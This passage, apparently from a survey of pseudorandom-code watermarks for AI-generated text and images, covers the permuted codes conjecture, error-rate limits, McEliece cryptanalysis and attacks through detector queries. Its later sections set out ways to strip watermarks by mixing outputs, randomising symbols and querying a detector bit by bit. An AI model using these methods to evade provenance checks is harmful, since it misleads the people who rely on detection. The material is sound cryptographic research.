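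Christ and colleagues state their theorem for any edit rate up to 1/400, but the constants in their proof do not quite support that figure. They treat a pair as intact if it receives up to 16 times the average number of edits, which makes the bound on the number of nearby strings too large. The argument works as described above if we replace 16 with 2 and use the tighter of their two bounds on nearby strings. They count only insertions and deletions as edits, so a substitution counts as two.

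The search for nearby strings is needed only because the guarantee has to hold for every large $n$. A decoder that accepted only exact matches would lose a pair to a single edit, so it would fail at a rate of about one edit per $2\log n$ bits. That rate shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, but slowly. At $n = 2^{20}$, a pair has 40 bits and the 1% search radius is less than one edit, so the search has no effect. The exact-match decoder still works at this size for any edits to 1% of the bits, because each edit destroys at most one pair and the attacker can overfill only about 41,000 lists.

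The encoder needs no extra step to hide the code. After scrambling the codeword and adding noise, it uses only random choices that it could make in public. If the scrambled codeword were uniformly random, the output would be too, so an observer who could tell the output from random could also tell scrambled codewords from random.

### Text with little entropy

Tolerating an edit rate of 1/400 is not enough by itself for a watermark, because the sampling step already introduces far more errors than that. If a share $\tfrac12 - p$ of the bits is wrong after embedding, with $p$ small, the decoder has to consider almost every string as a possible original. For a pair of $2\log n$ bits, the number of candidates is about $n^{2(1-p^2)}$, which is close to $n^2$. Divided among $n$ lists and summed over all the runs in the text, this gives each list far more candidates than the $n$ symbols of the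 alphabet, so every list would contain every symbol and give the decoder no information.

This happens because half of each pair is an address. Removing the addresses would leave fewer candidates, but an attacker could then shift symbols by unknown distances with a few deletions. Christ and colleagues instead keep the addresses and attach more data to each one, using a *folded Reed–Solomon code*, in which one symbol is a group of $s$ consecutive values of the polynomial. An address plus a folded symbol takes $(s+1)\log n$ bits, so a list receives on the order of $n^{(s+1)(1-p^2)}$ candidates, while there are $n^s$ possible symbols. Once $(s+1)p^2$ is well above 1, each list contains only a tiny share of the possible symbols and is informative again. The paper sets $s = 8/p^2$.

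The resulting theorem is the first to show that an undetectable watermark can tolerate a constant rate of edits in text with constant entropy per token. For any constant $\alpha > 0$, the watermark survives edits to about $\alpha^7$ of the text, up to logarithmic factors, even if the attacker has the key and unlimited time. The theorem treats the text as binary, so each token is one bit. It requires an excerpt to have at least $8\alpha$ bits of empirical entropy per token, plus a fixed number of bits, about $2.8$ times the codeword length, to allow for incomplete codewords at its two ends.

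The exponent 7 comes from three losses:

- A codeword's stretch of text with more than $4\alpha$ bits of entropy per position has a margin of at least $p = \alpha^2$ below an error rate of one half.
- With that margin, the code can absorb a further share of edits of about $p^3 = \alpha^6$. One factor of $p$ is lost because perhaps only a share $p/2$ of the address-symbol blocks have errors far enough below one half, and the attacker can concentrate edits on those. The other two come from the search radius, which has to stay below about $p^2$ to keep the lists short.
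- As few as a share $\alpha$ of the codewords may lie in stretches with that much entropy. The attacker can ignore the others, which brings the rate down to $\alpha^7$.

These rates are tiny. A binary position has at most about one bit of entropy on average, so $\alpha$ is at most 1/8 and $\alpha^7$ at most one in two million. The constants in the proof reduce this to less than one edit in 20 billion bits. At $\alpha = 1/8$, the folding parameter $s$ is 32,768, and the detector's running time is $\lambda^{O(1/\alpha^4)}$, a polynomial whose exponent is proportional to $s$. Christ and colleagues list a better exponent and a faster detector as open questions. Their theorem shows that such a watermark is possible under their conjecture, but nobody could deploy the construction with these parameters.

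The theorem's formal statement guarantees detection if any excerpt of the text has enough entropy, but the edit budget is a share of the whole text. In a long and otherwise predictable document, an attacker could use the whole budget to delete the one unpredictable passage. The proof works when the excerpt makes up at least about a third of the text.

The bound on embedding errors also assumes that the prompt does not depend on the key. It therefore doesn't strictly cover a user who writes a second prompt after reading a watermarked reply, a gap that Cohen and colleagues criticised in earlier definitions. An efficient user without the key should gain nothing from this, because prompts that made the embedding fail unusually often would let them distinguish codewords from random strings. This argument relies on the permuted codes conjecture, so robustness in an ordinary conversation depends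 on an unproven assumption, unlike robustness of the bare code. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who writes the prompt knowing the key.

### The permuted codes conjecture

Undetectability rests on one assumption, the *permuted codes conjecture*. Let $C$ be a linear code of length $n$ over an alphabet of $q$ symbols, and let the secret be a random reordering $\sigma$ of the positions and random relabellings $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ of the symbols, one for each position. Each of $T$ samples is a fresh random codeword, scrambled with the same secret, with each symbol then replaced by a random one with probability $\eta$. The conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell these samples from $T$ uniformly random strings. It covers every family of linear codes with a dual distance of at least $n^c$ for a constant $c > 0$, every constant noise rate $\eta > 0$ and every $T$ polynomial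 in $n$.

Christ and colleagues deliberately made this claim sweeping to give cryptanalysts a broad target. Their constructions need it only for particular codes. Even if it failed for some unusual code, the version for Reed–Solomon codes might still hold. The watermark for low-entropy text needs a separate version, because a folded Reed–Solomon code is not linear over its enlarged alphabet.

They also suggest, without proof, that the conjecture may hold against attackers who run for $2^{n^c}$ steps. This would improve on earlier pseudorandom codes, all of which an observer can recognise in $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps.

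### Evidence from an older conjecture

The oldest support comes from an unrelated problem, *private information retrieval*, in which a user fetches an entry from a database without the server learning which one. In 2017 two groups proposed schemes in which the server prepares the database once and can then answer each query without reading all of it. The security of these schemes relied on a conjecture that became known as *permuted puzzles*. Christ and colleagues prove that a 2021 version of that conjecture implies their own.

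A permuted puzzle also starts from a random codeword, but it erases some of the symbols and applies one random permutation to all pairs of a position and a symbol, so the observer sees a set of meaningless labels. To convert puzzles into permuted codewords, an algorithm first has to work out which labels belong to the same position. A codeword has only one symbol in each position, so two labels from the same position never appear in the same sample. Two labels from different positions appear together with probability at least $1/(nq)^2$. After $\lambda (nq)^2$ samples, the chance that a given pair from different positions has never appeared together is at most about $e^{-\lambda}$, so the algorithm can group the labels by position almost without error. It then relabels each group at random and fills the erased positions with random symbols.

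The last step turns erasures into substitutions, which are harder for an observer to handle because nothing marks them. An efficient attack on permuted codes would therefore also break permuted puzzles, but permuted codes could remain secure even if permuted puzzles were broken.

This is useful because two research communities now have a reason to study closely related problems. But the hardness of permuted puzzles is also unproven. The 2017 proposal included a simplified "toy conjecture", without erasures or noise, to encourage analysis. *A Note on the Permuted Puzzles Toy Conjecture* (2021), by Keller Blackwell and Mary Wootters, showed that the toy conjecture is false, though the attack does not apply to the full conjecture. Boyle, Holmgren, Ma and Weiss independently found similar results.

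### What an observer can learn from a few codewords

The theorem that a few scrambled codewords over a constant alphabet are almost uniform needs no conjecture, but its guarantee soon runs out. Let $d$ be the dual distance, and let $M$ be the number of possible tallies of symbol patterns across the $T$ samples. The statistical distance from uniform is then at most

$$M\,(1-\eta)^{d/2}\,n\,T, \qquad\text{with}\quad M = \binom{n+q^T-1}{n}.$$

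The factor $(1-\eta)^{d/2}$ is the protection the noise provides. For a binary code with a million positions, a dual distance of 4,000 and $\eta = 0.2$, the bound is about $2^{-114}$ for five codewords. For six codewords it is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. A provider produces far more than five codewords, and beyond five the scheme's security rests only on the conjecture.

The bound works only for the substitution code over a small alphabet, because $q^T$ is too large for the Reed–Solomon codes in the edit-robust construction, even when $T = 1$.

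The bound does give some reassurance beyond a handful of samples. Christ and colleagues note that their argument also rules out linear tests, in which the observer looks for a bias in some sum of the bits. Researchers often judge new LPN-style assumptions by whether they resist such tests.

The *low-degree conjecture* says roughly that if low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish a noisy, position-symmetric distribution from a uniform one, then no efficient algorithm can. The permuted codes conjecture relies on a similar idea, because a large dual distance defeats low-degree polynomials. Christ and colleagues prove a special case of the low-degree conjecture, but Buhai, Hsieh, Jain and Kothari showed in 2025 that it is false in general. A large dual distance plus noise is therefore a sensible reason to expect hardness, but does not guarantee it.

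### Why each of the three scrambling steps matters

The scrambling combines a secret reordering, secret relabellings and noise. For each of the three, some code becomes recognisable if the encoder leaves that step out:

| Step left out | Attack |
|---|---|
| Noise | The 2021 attacks on the toy conjecture recognise Reed–Solomon codes |
| Relabelling | A rank calculation recognises Reed–Solomon codes |
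| Reordering | Adding two samples of a binary code cancels the relabelling, and the code's own decoder recognises the sum |
| None | No known attack |

The paper's new rank calculation shows how easily a code can be exposed. Suppose the encoder reorders the positions and adds noise but does not relabel the symbols. An observer who collects five Reed–Solomon codewords has a column of five symbols for each position. Without noise, the column for the point $x$ contains $p_1(x), \dots, p_5(x)$, where each $p_i$ is a polynomial of degree at most $k$. For $n = 2^{20}$ and $k = 16$, any product of up to 256 of these values is a polynomial in $x$ of degree at most $16 \cdot 256 = 4{,}096$.

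The observer builds a table with one column per position and one row for every such product. Every polynomial of degree at most 4,096 is a combination of 4,097 basic ones, so the table has at most 4,097 independent rows. Reordering the positions shuffles the columns without changing this limit. With the paper's noise rate of 1/32, about 15% of the columns contain an error, which raises the limit to about 158,000. For five random strings, the expected number of independent rows is at least 629,000, so the observer can tell the two cases apart with simple linear algebra. Relabelling each position separately prevents this, because products of relabelled symbols no longer follow any polynomial.

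For binary codes, relabelling adds almost no secrecy, because adding two codewords cancels it. The secrecy of a binary permuted code therefore depends only on the reordering and the noise. Christ and Gunn had already suggested such a scheme in 2024 as a heuristic, without strong evidence that its codewords look random.

Each step is necessary, but the three together may not be sufficient. The table can also be read as a warning, since cryptanalysts have found an efficient attack on every weaker variant, and one of those variants had been a published conjecture for four years.

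### Cryptanalysis in 2026

The permuted codes conjecture is less than a year old in its present form. No attack on it seems to have appeared by early October 2026, but there has been progress on a related problem. The McEliece cryptosystem dates from the 1970s. Its public key is a generator table of a code that is easy to decode for someone who knows its hidden structure. A sender encrypts a message by encoding it with the table and adding errors.

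In August 2026 Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues (2026), in *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem*, presented an algorithm that distinguishes such a table from a random one in $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps. It sets one column aside, computes polynomials that vanish at all the others, and checks whether they also vanish at that column, as they must if the table has hidden structure. Like the rank calculation, the algorithm exploits the fact that the columns lie on a low-degree curve. Vedenev (2026), in *Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes*, then proposed a way to recover the whole key from essentially one run of the algorithm.

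Nobody can carry out this attack on standard key sizes. According to the estimates summarised in *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding* (Ivezic, 2026), it would take between $2^{114}$ and $2^{124}$ operations and at least 13 exabytes of storage. Ghoshal and colleagues also extend the attack to recover a message from a noisy codeword, but this version relies on heuristics.

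The algorithm and permuted codes have related origins. According to Ivezic, the algorithm came out of a failed attempt to build the same kind of private information retrieval for which permuted puzzles were invented. Yuval Ishai, one of the algorithm's inventors, also helped propose the puzzles in 2017 and later suggested them to Christ and colleagues as a basis for their code.

It is unclear whether the method carries over, because it needs an error-free generator table as input, whereas an observer of permuted codes sees only noisy codewords. The edit-robust code also relabels the symbols in a way that destroys polynomial relations. Binary permuted codes lack this second protection, so they seem more vulnerable. An attack that runs in $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps would remove permuted codes' main secrecy advantage over the sparse parity-check code.

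### No public encoding key and no proof from LPN

Permuted codes use the same permutations for encoding and decoding, so anyone who receives the detection key can also produce watermarked text. Christ and Gunn's code has a public encoding key, but Christ and colleagues do not know how to obtain one for permuted codes with their techniques. For a binary code, publishing the scrambled generator table, as in McEliece, would give observers codewords without noise, and the conjecture only covers noisy ones.

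A proof from an established assumption is also missing. Researchers have studied LPN for decades, and Christ and Gunn can base their code on a strong form of it. It is still open whether LPN or a similar standard problem implies a pseudorandom code that withstands attacks of $2^{n^c}$ steps.

A pseudorandom code that tolerates a constant rate of random errors has to rest on the assumption that some particular problem is hard. Garg, Gunn and Wang proved in 2025 that no black-box construction, meaning one that uses a tool without relying on its internal workings, can build such a code from general cryptographic tools. The announcement by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025) lists tools as powerful as idealised program obfuscation among those that are not enough. If the error rate shrinks to zero as the code gets longer, one-way functions are enough, and these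 are about the weakest tool in cryptography. Designers who want to tolerate a constant error rate have to choose between an old hardness assumption and a new one.

*High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) provides both missing features for edits, a public encoding key and security based on LPN-type problems. It converts any pseudorandom code that survives substitutions into one that survives insertions and deletions, without further assumptions, and it gets both features when applied to Christ and Gunn's code. But the resulting code presumably inherits that code's weakness to an attacker who holds the detection key. A designer could use a permuted code instead, but would again lose the public key and the link to LPN.

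## How many errors each kind of attacker can be allowed

For substitutions in a code whose only message is "marked", the highest tolerable error rate depends on the size of the alphabet, not on the attacker's computing power or possession of the detection key. Codes that carry several messages have a lower limit, which applies as soon as the attacker has seen two outputs. The results for specific codes do differ by attacker. The parity-check code tolerates errors in almost half its bits if the attacker lacks the key. Against an attacker who has the key, Christ and colleagues state their theorem only for up to one edit per 400 bits.

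### Random symbols erase any watermark

Mazor and colleagues showed by a counting argument that an attacker who may change half the tokens of a random binary text can reach a version that the detector misses. The attacker can do this without searching, by submitting fresh coin flips in place of the codeword, because a sound detector almost never flags them. The coin flips differ from the codeword in at most half the positions with probability at least $\tfrac12$, so an attacker who may change 50% of the bits escapes detection about half the time. With a limit of 51% and 10,000 bits, this works about 98% of the time.

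Therefore, no zero-bit binary code can tolerate errors in half its bits. The attack requires only coin flips, without a key or a second output, so the limit applies even to the weakest attacker.

*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* extends the argument to an alphabet of $q$ symbols. A random symbol matches the original with probability $1/q$, so replacing every symbol changes a share

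$$\alpha^* = 1 - \frac1q$$

of them on average. This is 50% for bits, 75% for four symbols and 96% for 25. A more lenient detector would not raise the limit. If it may flag unrelated strings with probability $c$, the attack still succeeds with probability close to $1-c$, so a detector that wrongly flags half of all unrelated text would still miss half of the erased watermarks.

A construction in the same paper shows that the limit is exact. The key is a random string, which is also the only codeword, and the detector accepts any string close enough to it. With 1,000 bits and a threshold of 400 changes, an unrelated string passes with a probability below one in a billion. An attacker who changes at most 400 bits of the codeword cannot evade detection, even with the key and unlimited time. This code would be useless as a watermark because it always produces the same string, but it proves that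 giving the attacker the key and unlimited computing power does not lower the limit for error correction alone.

The formula can be misleading for text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives a ceiling of 99.999%, but a position where the model would choose between two equally likely tokens behaves like a single bit. An attacker who picks between the two at random changes the token only half the time.

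An attacker can also get close to the ceiling without trying to randomise anything. The same paper tested the image watermark by Gunn, Zhao and Song, which hides a codeword in the signs of 16,384 internal numbers. Noise, blur and colour changes flipped at most 26% of the signs, and heavy JPEG compression flipped 32%. Cropping 15 pixels from each side of a 512-pixel image and resizing it flipped nearly 50%, although the picture looked the same. In more than a thousand trials, the decoder never recovered the codeword.

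In the paper's detailed example, 48.07% of the signs had flipped. That is still below the ceiling, and a provider who had kept a copy of the codeword could have recognised the image, because the match is about five standard deviations better than chance. For a detector that relies on parity checks, even checks on three positions have a bias of only $0.0386^3$, or about $6 \times 10^{-5}$, so detection would need around 300 million checks, but a codeword of 16,384 bits has at most 16,384 independent ones.

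### Mixing two outputs

A code that carries a message has a lower ceiling if its codewords must look random. Suppose that a single-bit code encodes 0 as $x_0$ and 1 as $x_1$. Both strings look random to an efficient observer, so they differ in about half their positions. The attacker keeps every bit on which they agree, and takes half of the remaining bits from $x_0$ and half from $x_1$. The table shows this for two words of 8 bits:

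| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0$, which encodes 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1$, which encodes 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed word | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The mixed word differs from $x_0$ at positions 6 and 8 and from $x_1$ at positions 2 and 4, so it differs from each in at most a quarter of the bits. The decoder can return only one answer, so if the attacker flips a coin to choose which word to claim as the original, the decoder is wrong at least half the time. Alrabiah and colleagues use this attack to show that no single-bit pseudorandom code can tolerate a quarter of its bits being wrong.

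The attacker only has to see two outputs with different messages and compare two strings. Extra computing power doesn't help, but the second output is essential. Silvio Micali and three co-authors describe a result by Gopalan, Lipton and Ding showing that two parties who share a secret key, and use each part of it only once, can correct errors at any rate below one half, because the secret scrambling turns the attacker's chosen errors into random noise. Seeing a second output therefore lowers the limit on correctable errors from one half to one quarter.

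The limit comes from the requirement that codewords look random. Without that requirement, a single-bit code could use all 0s for one message and all 1s for the other, and a majority vote would correct any error rate below one half. The limit doesn't apply to a zero-bit code, because a mixture of two marked texts should still count as marked.

For a watermark that carries a message, a 25% limit on the error rate is a serious restriction, because embedding alone can cause that many errors. The sampling rule from the first section gives an average error rate of $\tfrac12$ minus the average of $\min(p, 1-p)$. To keep this below 25%, the text needs at least half a bit of entropy per binary position, but a token with one bit of entropy and a 17-bit label has only 0.06 bits per position. The theorem for single-bit codes therefore does not cover such text, even if nobody edits it.

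A provider can avoid the lower limit on the error rate by accepting an ambiguous answer. In the single-bit code of Alrabiah and colleagues, the correct detector fires at any error rate below one half. If both detectors fire, the provider can report both messages instead of nothing. When a watermark traces a text to an account, naming two accounts may even be correct, since someone may have combined outputs from both.

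### What coding theory gained from bounded channels

Lipton (1994), in *A new approach to information theory*, proposed treating a noisy channel as an adversary that can only run efficient computations. If the channel has unlimited time, as in classical theory, a binary code that carries long messages efficiently can only correct errors in fewer than a quarter of its bits. With more errors, the receiver can at best produce a short list of candidates that contains the right message, which is called *list decoding*.

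In 2005 Micali, Peikert and colleagues, in *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise*, used Lipton's assumption to pick the right message from the list:

1. The sender adds a counter to the message, signs both with a secret key, and encodes the message, counter and signature together.
2. The receiver list-decodes the damaged string.
3. The receiver discards every candidate without a valid signature. An efficient channel cannot forge one.
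4. Old messages also carry valid signatures, so the receiver picks the candidate with the highest counter.

This scheme corrects errors at any rate below one half over a binary alphabet, twice the classical limit, and needs only a one-way function. Over a large alphabet, a code with information rate $R$ (message length divided by codeword length) corrects errors in a fraction $1-\sqrt R$ of the symbols. At $R = 0.04$ that is 80%, compared with 48% for a channel with unlimited computing power.

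The assumption about computing power is essential here because the channel knows everything the receiver knows. A channel with unlimited time could forge signatures or search for a string that the receiver decodes wrongly, and Micali and colleagues prove that the binary limit would fall back to one quarter. Earlier schemes in which the sender and receiver shared a secret would have worked even against an unlimited channel, and the assumption only let them share a shorter secret.

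A watermark cannot use this method as it stands because the method needs a counter and the generator remembers nothing about earlier replies. Micali and colleagues prove that if neither the sender nor the receiver keeps any state, an efficient channel can defeat a binary code at any error rate above one quarter. They use the mixing attack, in which the channel delivers one message intact and then replaces the next with a string halfway between the two. Without a counter, the receiver cannot tell which message came later.

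Giving the generator a counter would not solve the problem. In the model of Micali and colleagues, the channel must deliver each message before it receives another, so the highest counter always belongs to the current message. A chatbot user can collect a thousand replies, then edit and publish the third. If the user has mixed in bits from a later reply, choosing the highest counter gives the wrong answer. Micali and colleagues say they can handle reordered messages if the receiver also keeps state, but a detector that receives texts from the internet has no sequence of messages to track.

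Some later codes need no state. In *Detecting and Correcting Computationally Bounded Errors*, Silbak and Wichs (2025) let the encoder draw fresh random bits for each message and assume only that one-way functions exist. Over a large constant alphabet, their code corrects errors in a share $\rho$ of the symbols at an information rate of about $1-\rho$, for any $\rho$ below one half. At a rate of 0.6, it corrects about 40% errors, whereas no code can correct more than 20% against a computationally unbounded channel. The gain requires randomness, because if the encoding were fixed, an efficient program could have the worst message and error pattern built in.

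But the ceiling of one half remains, because the channel can overwrite half the codeword with part of a fresh encoding of another message. As the information rate falls towards zero, the limit for a computationally unbounded channel also rises to one half, so the advantage of assuming a bounded channel disappears. The construction in *Transparent error correcting in a computationally bounded world*, by Grossman, Holmgren and Yogev, also needs no secret keys or state, only a public random string and a strong assumption about hash functions. It extends to binary codes, but the same overwriting attack applies there, so its gain must be a higher information rate at error fractions below one quarter. The main benefit of Lipton's assumption therefore does not apply to a code that carries only "marked", which has no information rate to improve.

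### Insertions and deletions

Over a binary alphabet, the maximum tolerable error rate is lower for edits than for substitutions. Two long random bit strings usually have a common subsequence about 81% as long as either string. An attacker can therefore turn a codeword into an unrelated random string by deleting about 19% of its bits and inserting as many new ones, or about 38% edits in total. A standard algorithm finds the subsequence without a key. Counting a substitution as one edit would lower the figure further. Over a large alphabet, unrelated strings have little in common, so the maximum approaches 100%.

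In *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks for Language Models*, the preprint of their paper on indexing codes, Golowich and Moitra (2024) gave the first undetectable watermark provably robust to a constant rate of arbitrary edits. They argue that a constant rate is the right standard because a lazy attacker can replace 5% of the words with synonyms without much loss of quality, and an honest editor makes changes at a similar steady rate.

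The construction starts from a binary code that survives substitutions and uses each symbol of a larger alphabet to name a position in the codeword. In simplified form, the encoder lists the positions that contain a 1. The codeword 01101001 has 1s at positions 2, 3, 5 and 8, so the encoder might write "5, 2, 8, 3". If the attacker deletes the 2 and inserts a 7, the decoder puts 1s at positions 3, 5, 7 and 8 and gets 00101011, which has two wrong bits. The other bits stay in place because each symbol gives its own location. Christ and colleagues later wrote addresses in binary next to the symbols for the same reason.

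The binary code relies on *local weak pseudorandom functions*, which are keyed functions whose outputs look random on random inputs, although each output depends on only about $\log n$ input bits. With 20 such bits and 10% errors, all 20 are unchanged about 12% of the time, which leaves the key holder a usable signal. Golowich and Moitra describe the assumption that such functions exist as qualitatively weaker than Christ and Gunn's assumption.

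The difficulty is that the alphabet must grow as a power of the security parameter. The text's entropy per token must also be at least a constant fraction of the maximum, which grows with the alphabet, while the entropy of English does not. Golowich and Moitra suggest grouping several tokens into one larger symbol. But at one bit of entropy per word, a symbol with 16 bits takes 16 words, and Alrabiah and colleagues point out that changing one word in each group changes every symbol. Deleting a single word is worse because it shifts the boundaries of all later groups.

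*High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (May 2026), by Shengtang Huang and three co-authors, keeps the binary alphabet and the public encoding key, but its code tolerates only $n^{1-c}$ edits in $n$ bits, for any constant $c > 0$, rather than a constant fraction. It uses a known random mapping that stretches a string so that edits become substitutions. The mapping copies the input one bit at a time, and after each copy it either moves to the next bit or repeats the current one. After an insertion or deletion, the copies of the original and edited strings tend to realign. If two strings are $k$ edits apart, their stretched versions differ in at most about $k^2$ positions, with constant probability.

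The encoder has to reverse this process, turning a substitution-robust codeword into a shorter string. Each time a bit of that string repeats, it must have the same value, but the codeword's bits look random. Half of the steps are repeats and half of those conflict, so the encoder has to flip about a quarter of the codeword's bits. The underlying code must therefore tolerate more than 25% errors. Zero-bit codes can do this, but single-bit codes that survive the mixing attack cannot.

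The tolerable edit rate shrinks as the text grows because $k$ edits to a block can become up to $k^2$ substitutions. At a constant edit rate of 5%, a block of $n$ bits has $0.05n$ edits and up to $(0.05n)^2$ substitutions, which exceeds $n$ once the block is longer than 400 bits. The code cannot become more secure unless its blocks grow, so the edit rate has to fall. The construction therefore concatenates many blocks with separate keys, and the decoder needs only one good block. Ignoring constants, a text of $N$ bits with $N^{1-c}$ edits allows blocks of about $N^{2c}$ bits. For a million bits and $c = 0.25$, that means blocks of 1,000 bits and an edit rate of about 3%. For $c = 0.1$, the edit rate rises to 25%, but the blocks shrink to 16 bits, which is far too short to hide a watermark.

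For ordinary text, the errors from embedding are a bigger obstacle than the attacker. A code that tolerates only a vanishing rate of edits gives no guarantee when embedding alone corrupts 47% of the bits.

### Comparing the codes

The table lists how many errors each code tolerates, what the attacker may have, and the assumption under which the codewords are hidden. "Strong LPN" is the version of LPN with a short secret.

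| Code | What the attacker has | Alphabet | Errors tolerated | Encoding key | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghentiyala and Guruswami, limited memory | Nothing; errors are random | Binary | Substitutions, below 1/2 | Secret | None, if the observer's time and memory are limited |
| Christ and Gunn | One output | Binary | Substitutions, below 1/2 | Public | Strong LPN, or LPN and planted XOR |
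| Alrabiah and colleagues, zero-bit | Many outputs and the encoding key | Binary | Substitutions, below 1/2 | Public | Strong LPN |
| Alrabiah and colleagues, single-bit | Many outputs and the encoding key | Binary | Substitutions, below 1/4 | Public | Strong LPN |
| Christ and colleagues, simple code | Detection key | Binary | Substitutions, just under 1/4 | Secret | Permuted codes conjecture |
| Golowich and Moitra | One output | Grows with the security parameter | Edits, constant rate | Secret | Local weak pseudorandom functions |
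| Huang and colleagues | One output | Binary | $n^{1-c}$ edits | Public | Same as Christ and Gunn |
| Christ and colleagues, edit code | Detection key | Binary | Edits, about 1/400 | Secret | Permuted codes conjecture |

Huang and colleagues list Golowich and Moitra's code as public-key, but Golowich and Moitra describe a secret key for both encoding and decoding, so the table lists the code as secret-key. Golowich and Moitra's indexing step could presumably be combined with Christ and Gunn's code to make a public-key version.

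For zero-bit codes and substitutions, the highest tolerable error rate is one half, whether the attacker is bounded or unbounded. Assuming a bounded attacker does not raise this ceiling, but it does allow public keys and better-studied assumptions. The simple permuted code in the table stops at a quarter because its decoder can no longer identify a unique codeword at that rate.

However, the folded Reed–Solomon code that Christ and colleagues built for low-entropy text can tolerate more errors. Suppose an attacker with the key flips 40% of all bits in any pattern. At least 11% of the blocks must then have an error rate of 45% or less, since otherwise the average would exceed 40%. The folded code's decoder can work from a small share of such blocks, so it should tolerate any substitution rate below one half, even from an attacker with the key and unlimited time. Detection would take an enormous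 amount of computation, however, since at 40% errors the paper's formula makes each folded symbol a group of 800 values. Keeping the key from the attacker therefore greatly reduces the computation needed to handle high error rates, although it does not raise the limit of one half.

The zero-bit code of Alrabiah and colleagues still has a public encoding key and is still based on LPN when the attacker has unlimited computing power, as long as the attacker lacks the detection key. The claim about public keys and assumptions therefore attributes them to the wrong restriction on the attacker. Only the hiding of the codewords, and none of the error rates in the table, depends on a limit on the attacker's running time.

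## Access to the detector: queries, a published key and forgery

A watermark that only its owner can test is of little use to a teacher or a newspaper, so providers have begun to open their detectors. Lee and Chang (2026) report in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* that Google already lets the public check content for its SynthID watermark and has announced an interface for automated queries, and that Anthropic has announced one for its text watermarks. They attribute the trend partly to the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act. A provider can also publish the detection key so that people can run the test themselves, but attackers can use either kind of access too.

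### What yes-or-no answers reveal

A watermark can be robust against an oblivious attacker and still fail against one who can query the model. In the counterexample by Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, the model stops watermarking whenever the prompt contains watermarked text, so an attacker can get unwatermarked text with two queries and no edits.

A detector can have a similar weakness. For example, a code could have an edit budget of 20% and a decoder that can still find the nearest codeword slightly beyond that. The decoder could then be changed so that, for strings just outside the budget, it returns one bit of the secret key, chosen by the position of the first altered symbol. Codewords still look random, the decoder still almost never flags unrelated strings, and every string within the budget still decodes. The altered code therefore meets every requirement for robustness against attackers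 who see many outputs, but anyone who can query the decoder can read a 10,000-bit key in 10,000 queries.

Ordinary detectors also leak information about the watermark, even when no one has built in a weakness. In the scheme of Zhao and colleagues, the green list is fixed. If half the vocabulary is green and the threshold is $z = 4$, the detector fires on a 200-token text with at least 129 green tokens. Starting from a text with 140, an attacker replaces random tokens one at a time and queries the detector after each, until it stops firing after about 60 replacements. The number of green tokens has then just dropped from 129 to 128, so the last replacement must have put a red word in place of a green one. The attacker can now learn the colour of any other word with one query by trying it in that position. The detector fires if the word is green and doesn't fire if it is red.

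To clean a second text of the same kind, the attacker needs about 17 queries to find 12 green tokens in it and about 24 to find 12 red replacements. With roughly 100 queries in all, the attacker reduces the edits needed from about 59 to 12.

Queries can also break the secrecy of a code that withstands attackers who know the key. They don't reduce the number of edits such a code tolerates, because someone with the key could compute the detector's answers anyway. But the answers may reveal something to an observer without the key. For example, the decoder of the permuted code with 1,024 bits and 32-bit messages accepts up to 204 errors. An attacker can flip bits of one output until the detector rejects it, then undo the last flip, which leaves a string exactly 204 errors from its codeword. Flipping one more bit of this string causes a rejection if that bit was right, but not if it was wrong.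 Testing each of the 1,024 bits this way reveals every error, including the random noise that the encoder added.

The permuted codes conjecture covers only noisy codewords, and the attacker now has clean ones. The attacker can work out the whole scrambled code from about 35 cleaned outputs, which take some 36,000 queries. The code has $2^{32}$ (about four billion) codewords, so an ordinary computer can recognise any later output by comparing it with all of them. A longer message would make this comparison harder, but the attacker would still have the error-free table that attacks on the McEliece cryptosystem take as input.

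### Ideal security

Alrabiah and colleagues define security against queries by comparing two worlds. In the real world, the attacker can query the code's encoder and decoder. In the ideal world there is no key, and the encoder answers every request with a fresh random string, which it stores with the message. The decoder compares each submitted string with the stored ones. If a stored string differs from the submitted one in at most a fraction $\delta$ of positions, the decoder returns the stored string's message, and otherwise it returns "nothing found". A code is an *ideal pseudorandom code* if no efficient attacker can tell the two worlds apart.

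This condition replaces three separate ones. Codewords must look random because the ideal encoder outputs random strings. Unrelated strings must decode to nothing, and codewords altered within the budget must decode correctly, because both happen in the ideal world. Queries also cannot reveal the key, since the ideal world has no key.

The definition also implies that a decoder can be too robust. Suppose the budget is 2,000 changes in 10,000 bits and the attacker makes 2,300. The ideal decoder returns nothing. A parity-check decoder may still recognise the string, depending on which secret checks the changes break, so its answer reveals information about the key. The decoder should therefore reject the string even when it could decode it. But a decoder without a record of past outputs can't determine exactly how far the string is from the original codeword.

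Alrabiah and colleagues solve this by making each codeword reproducible from its own contents. The encoder draws a random seed $r$ and applies a pseudorandom function to $r$ and the message $m$. It splits the result into a tag $R_1$ and a string $R_2$, which it uses in place of its own random choices:

$$(R_1, R_2) = \mathsf{PRF}_{sk}(r \,\|\, m), \qquad c = \mathsf{Encode}_{sk}(r \,\|\, m \,\|\, R_1;\ R_2),$$

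where $\|$ joins strings together. To test a string, the decoder does the following:

1. It runs the ordinary decoder to recover $r$, $m$ and the tag.
2. It recomputes $R_1$ and $R_2$ from $r$ and $m$, and rejects if the tag is wrong.
3. It encodes the message again with $R_2$, which reproduces the codeword exactly, noise included. It then counts the differences and rejects if there are more than $\delta n$.

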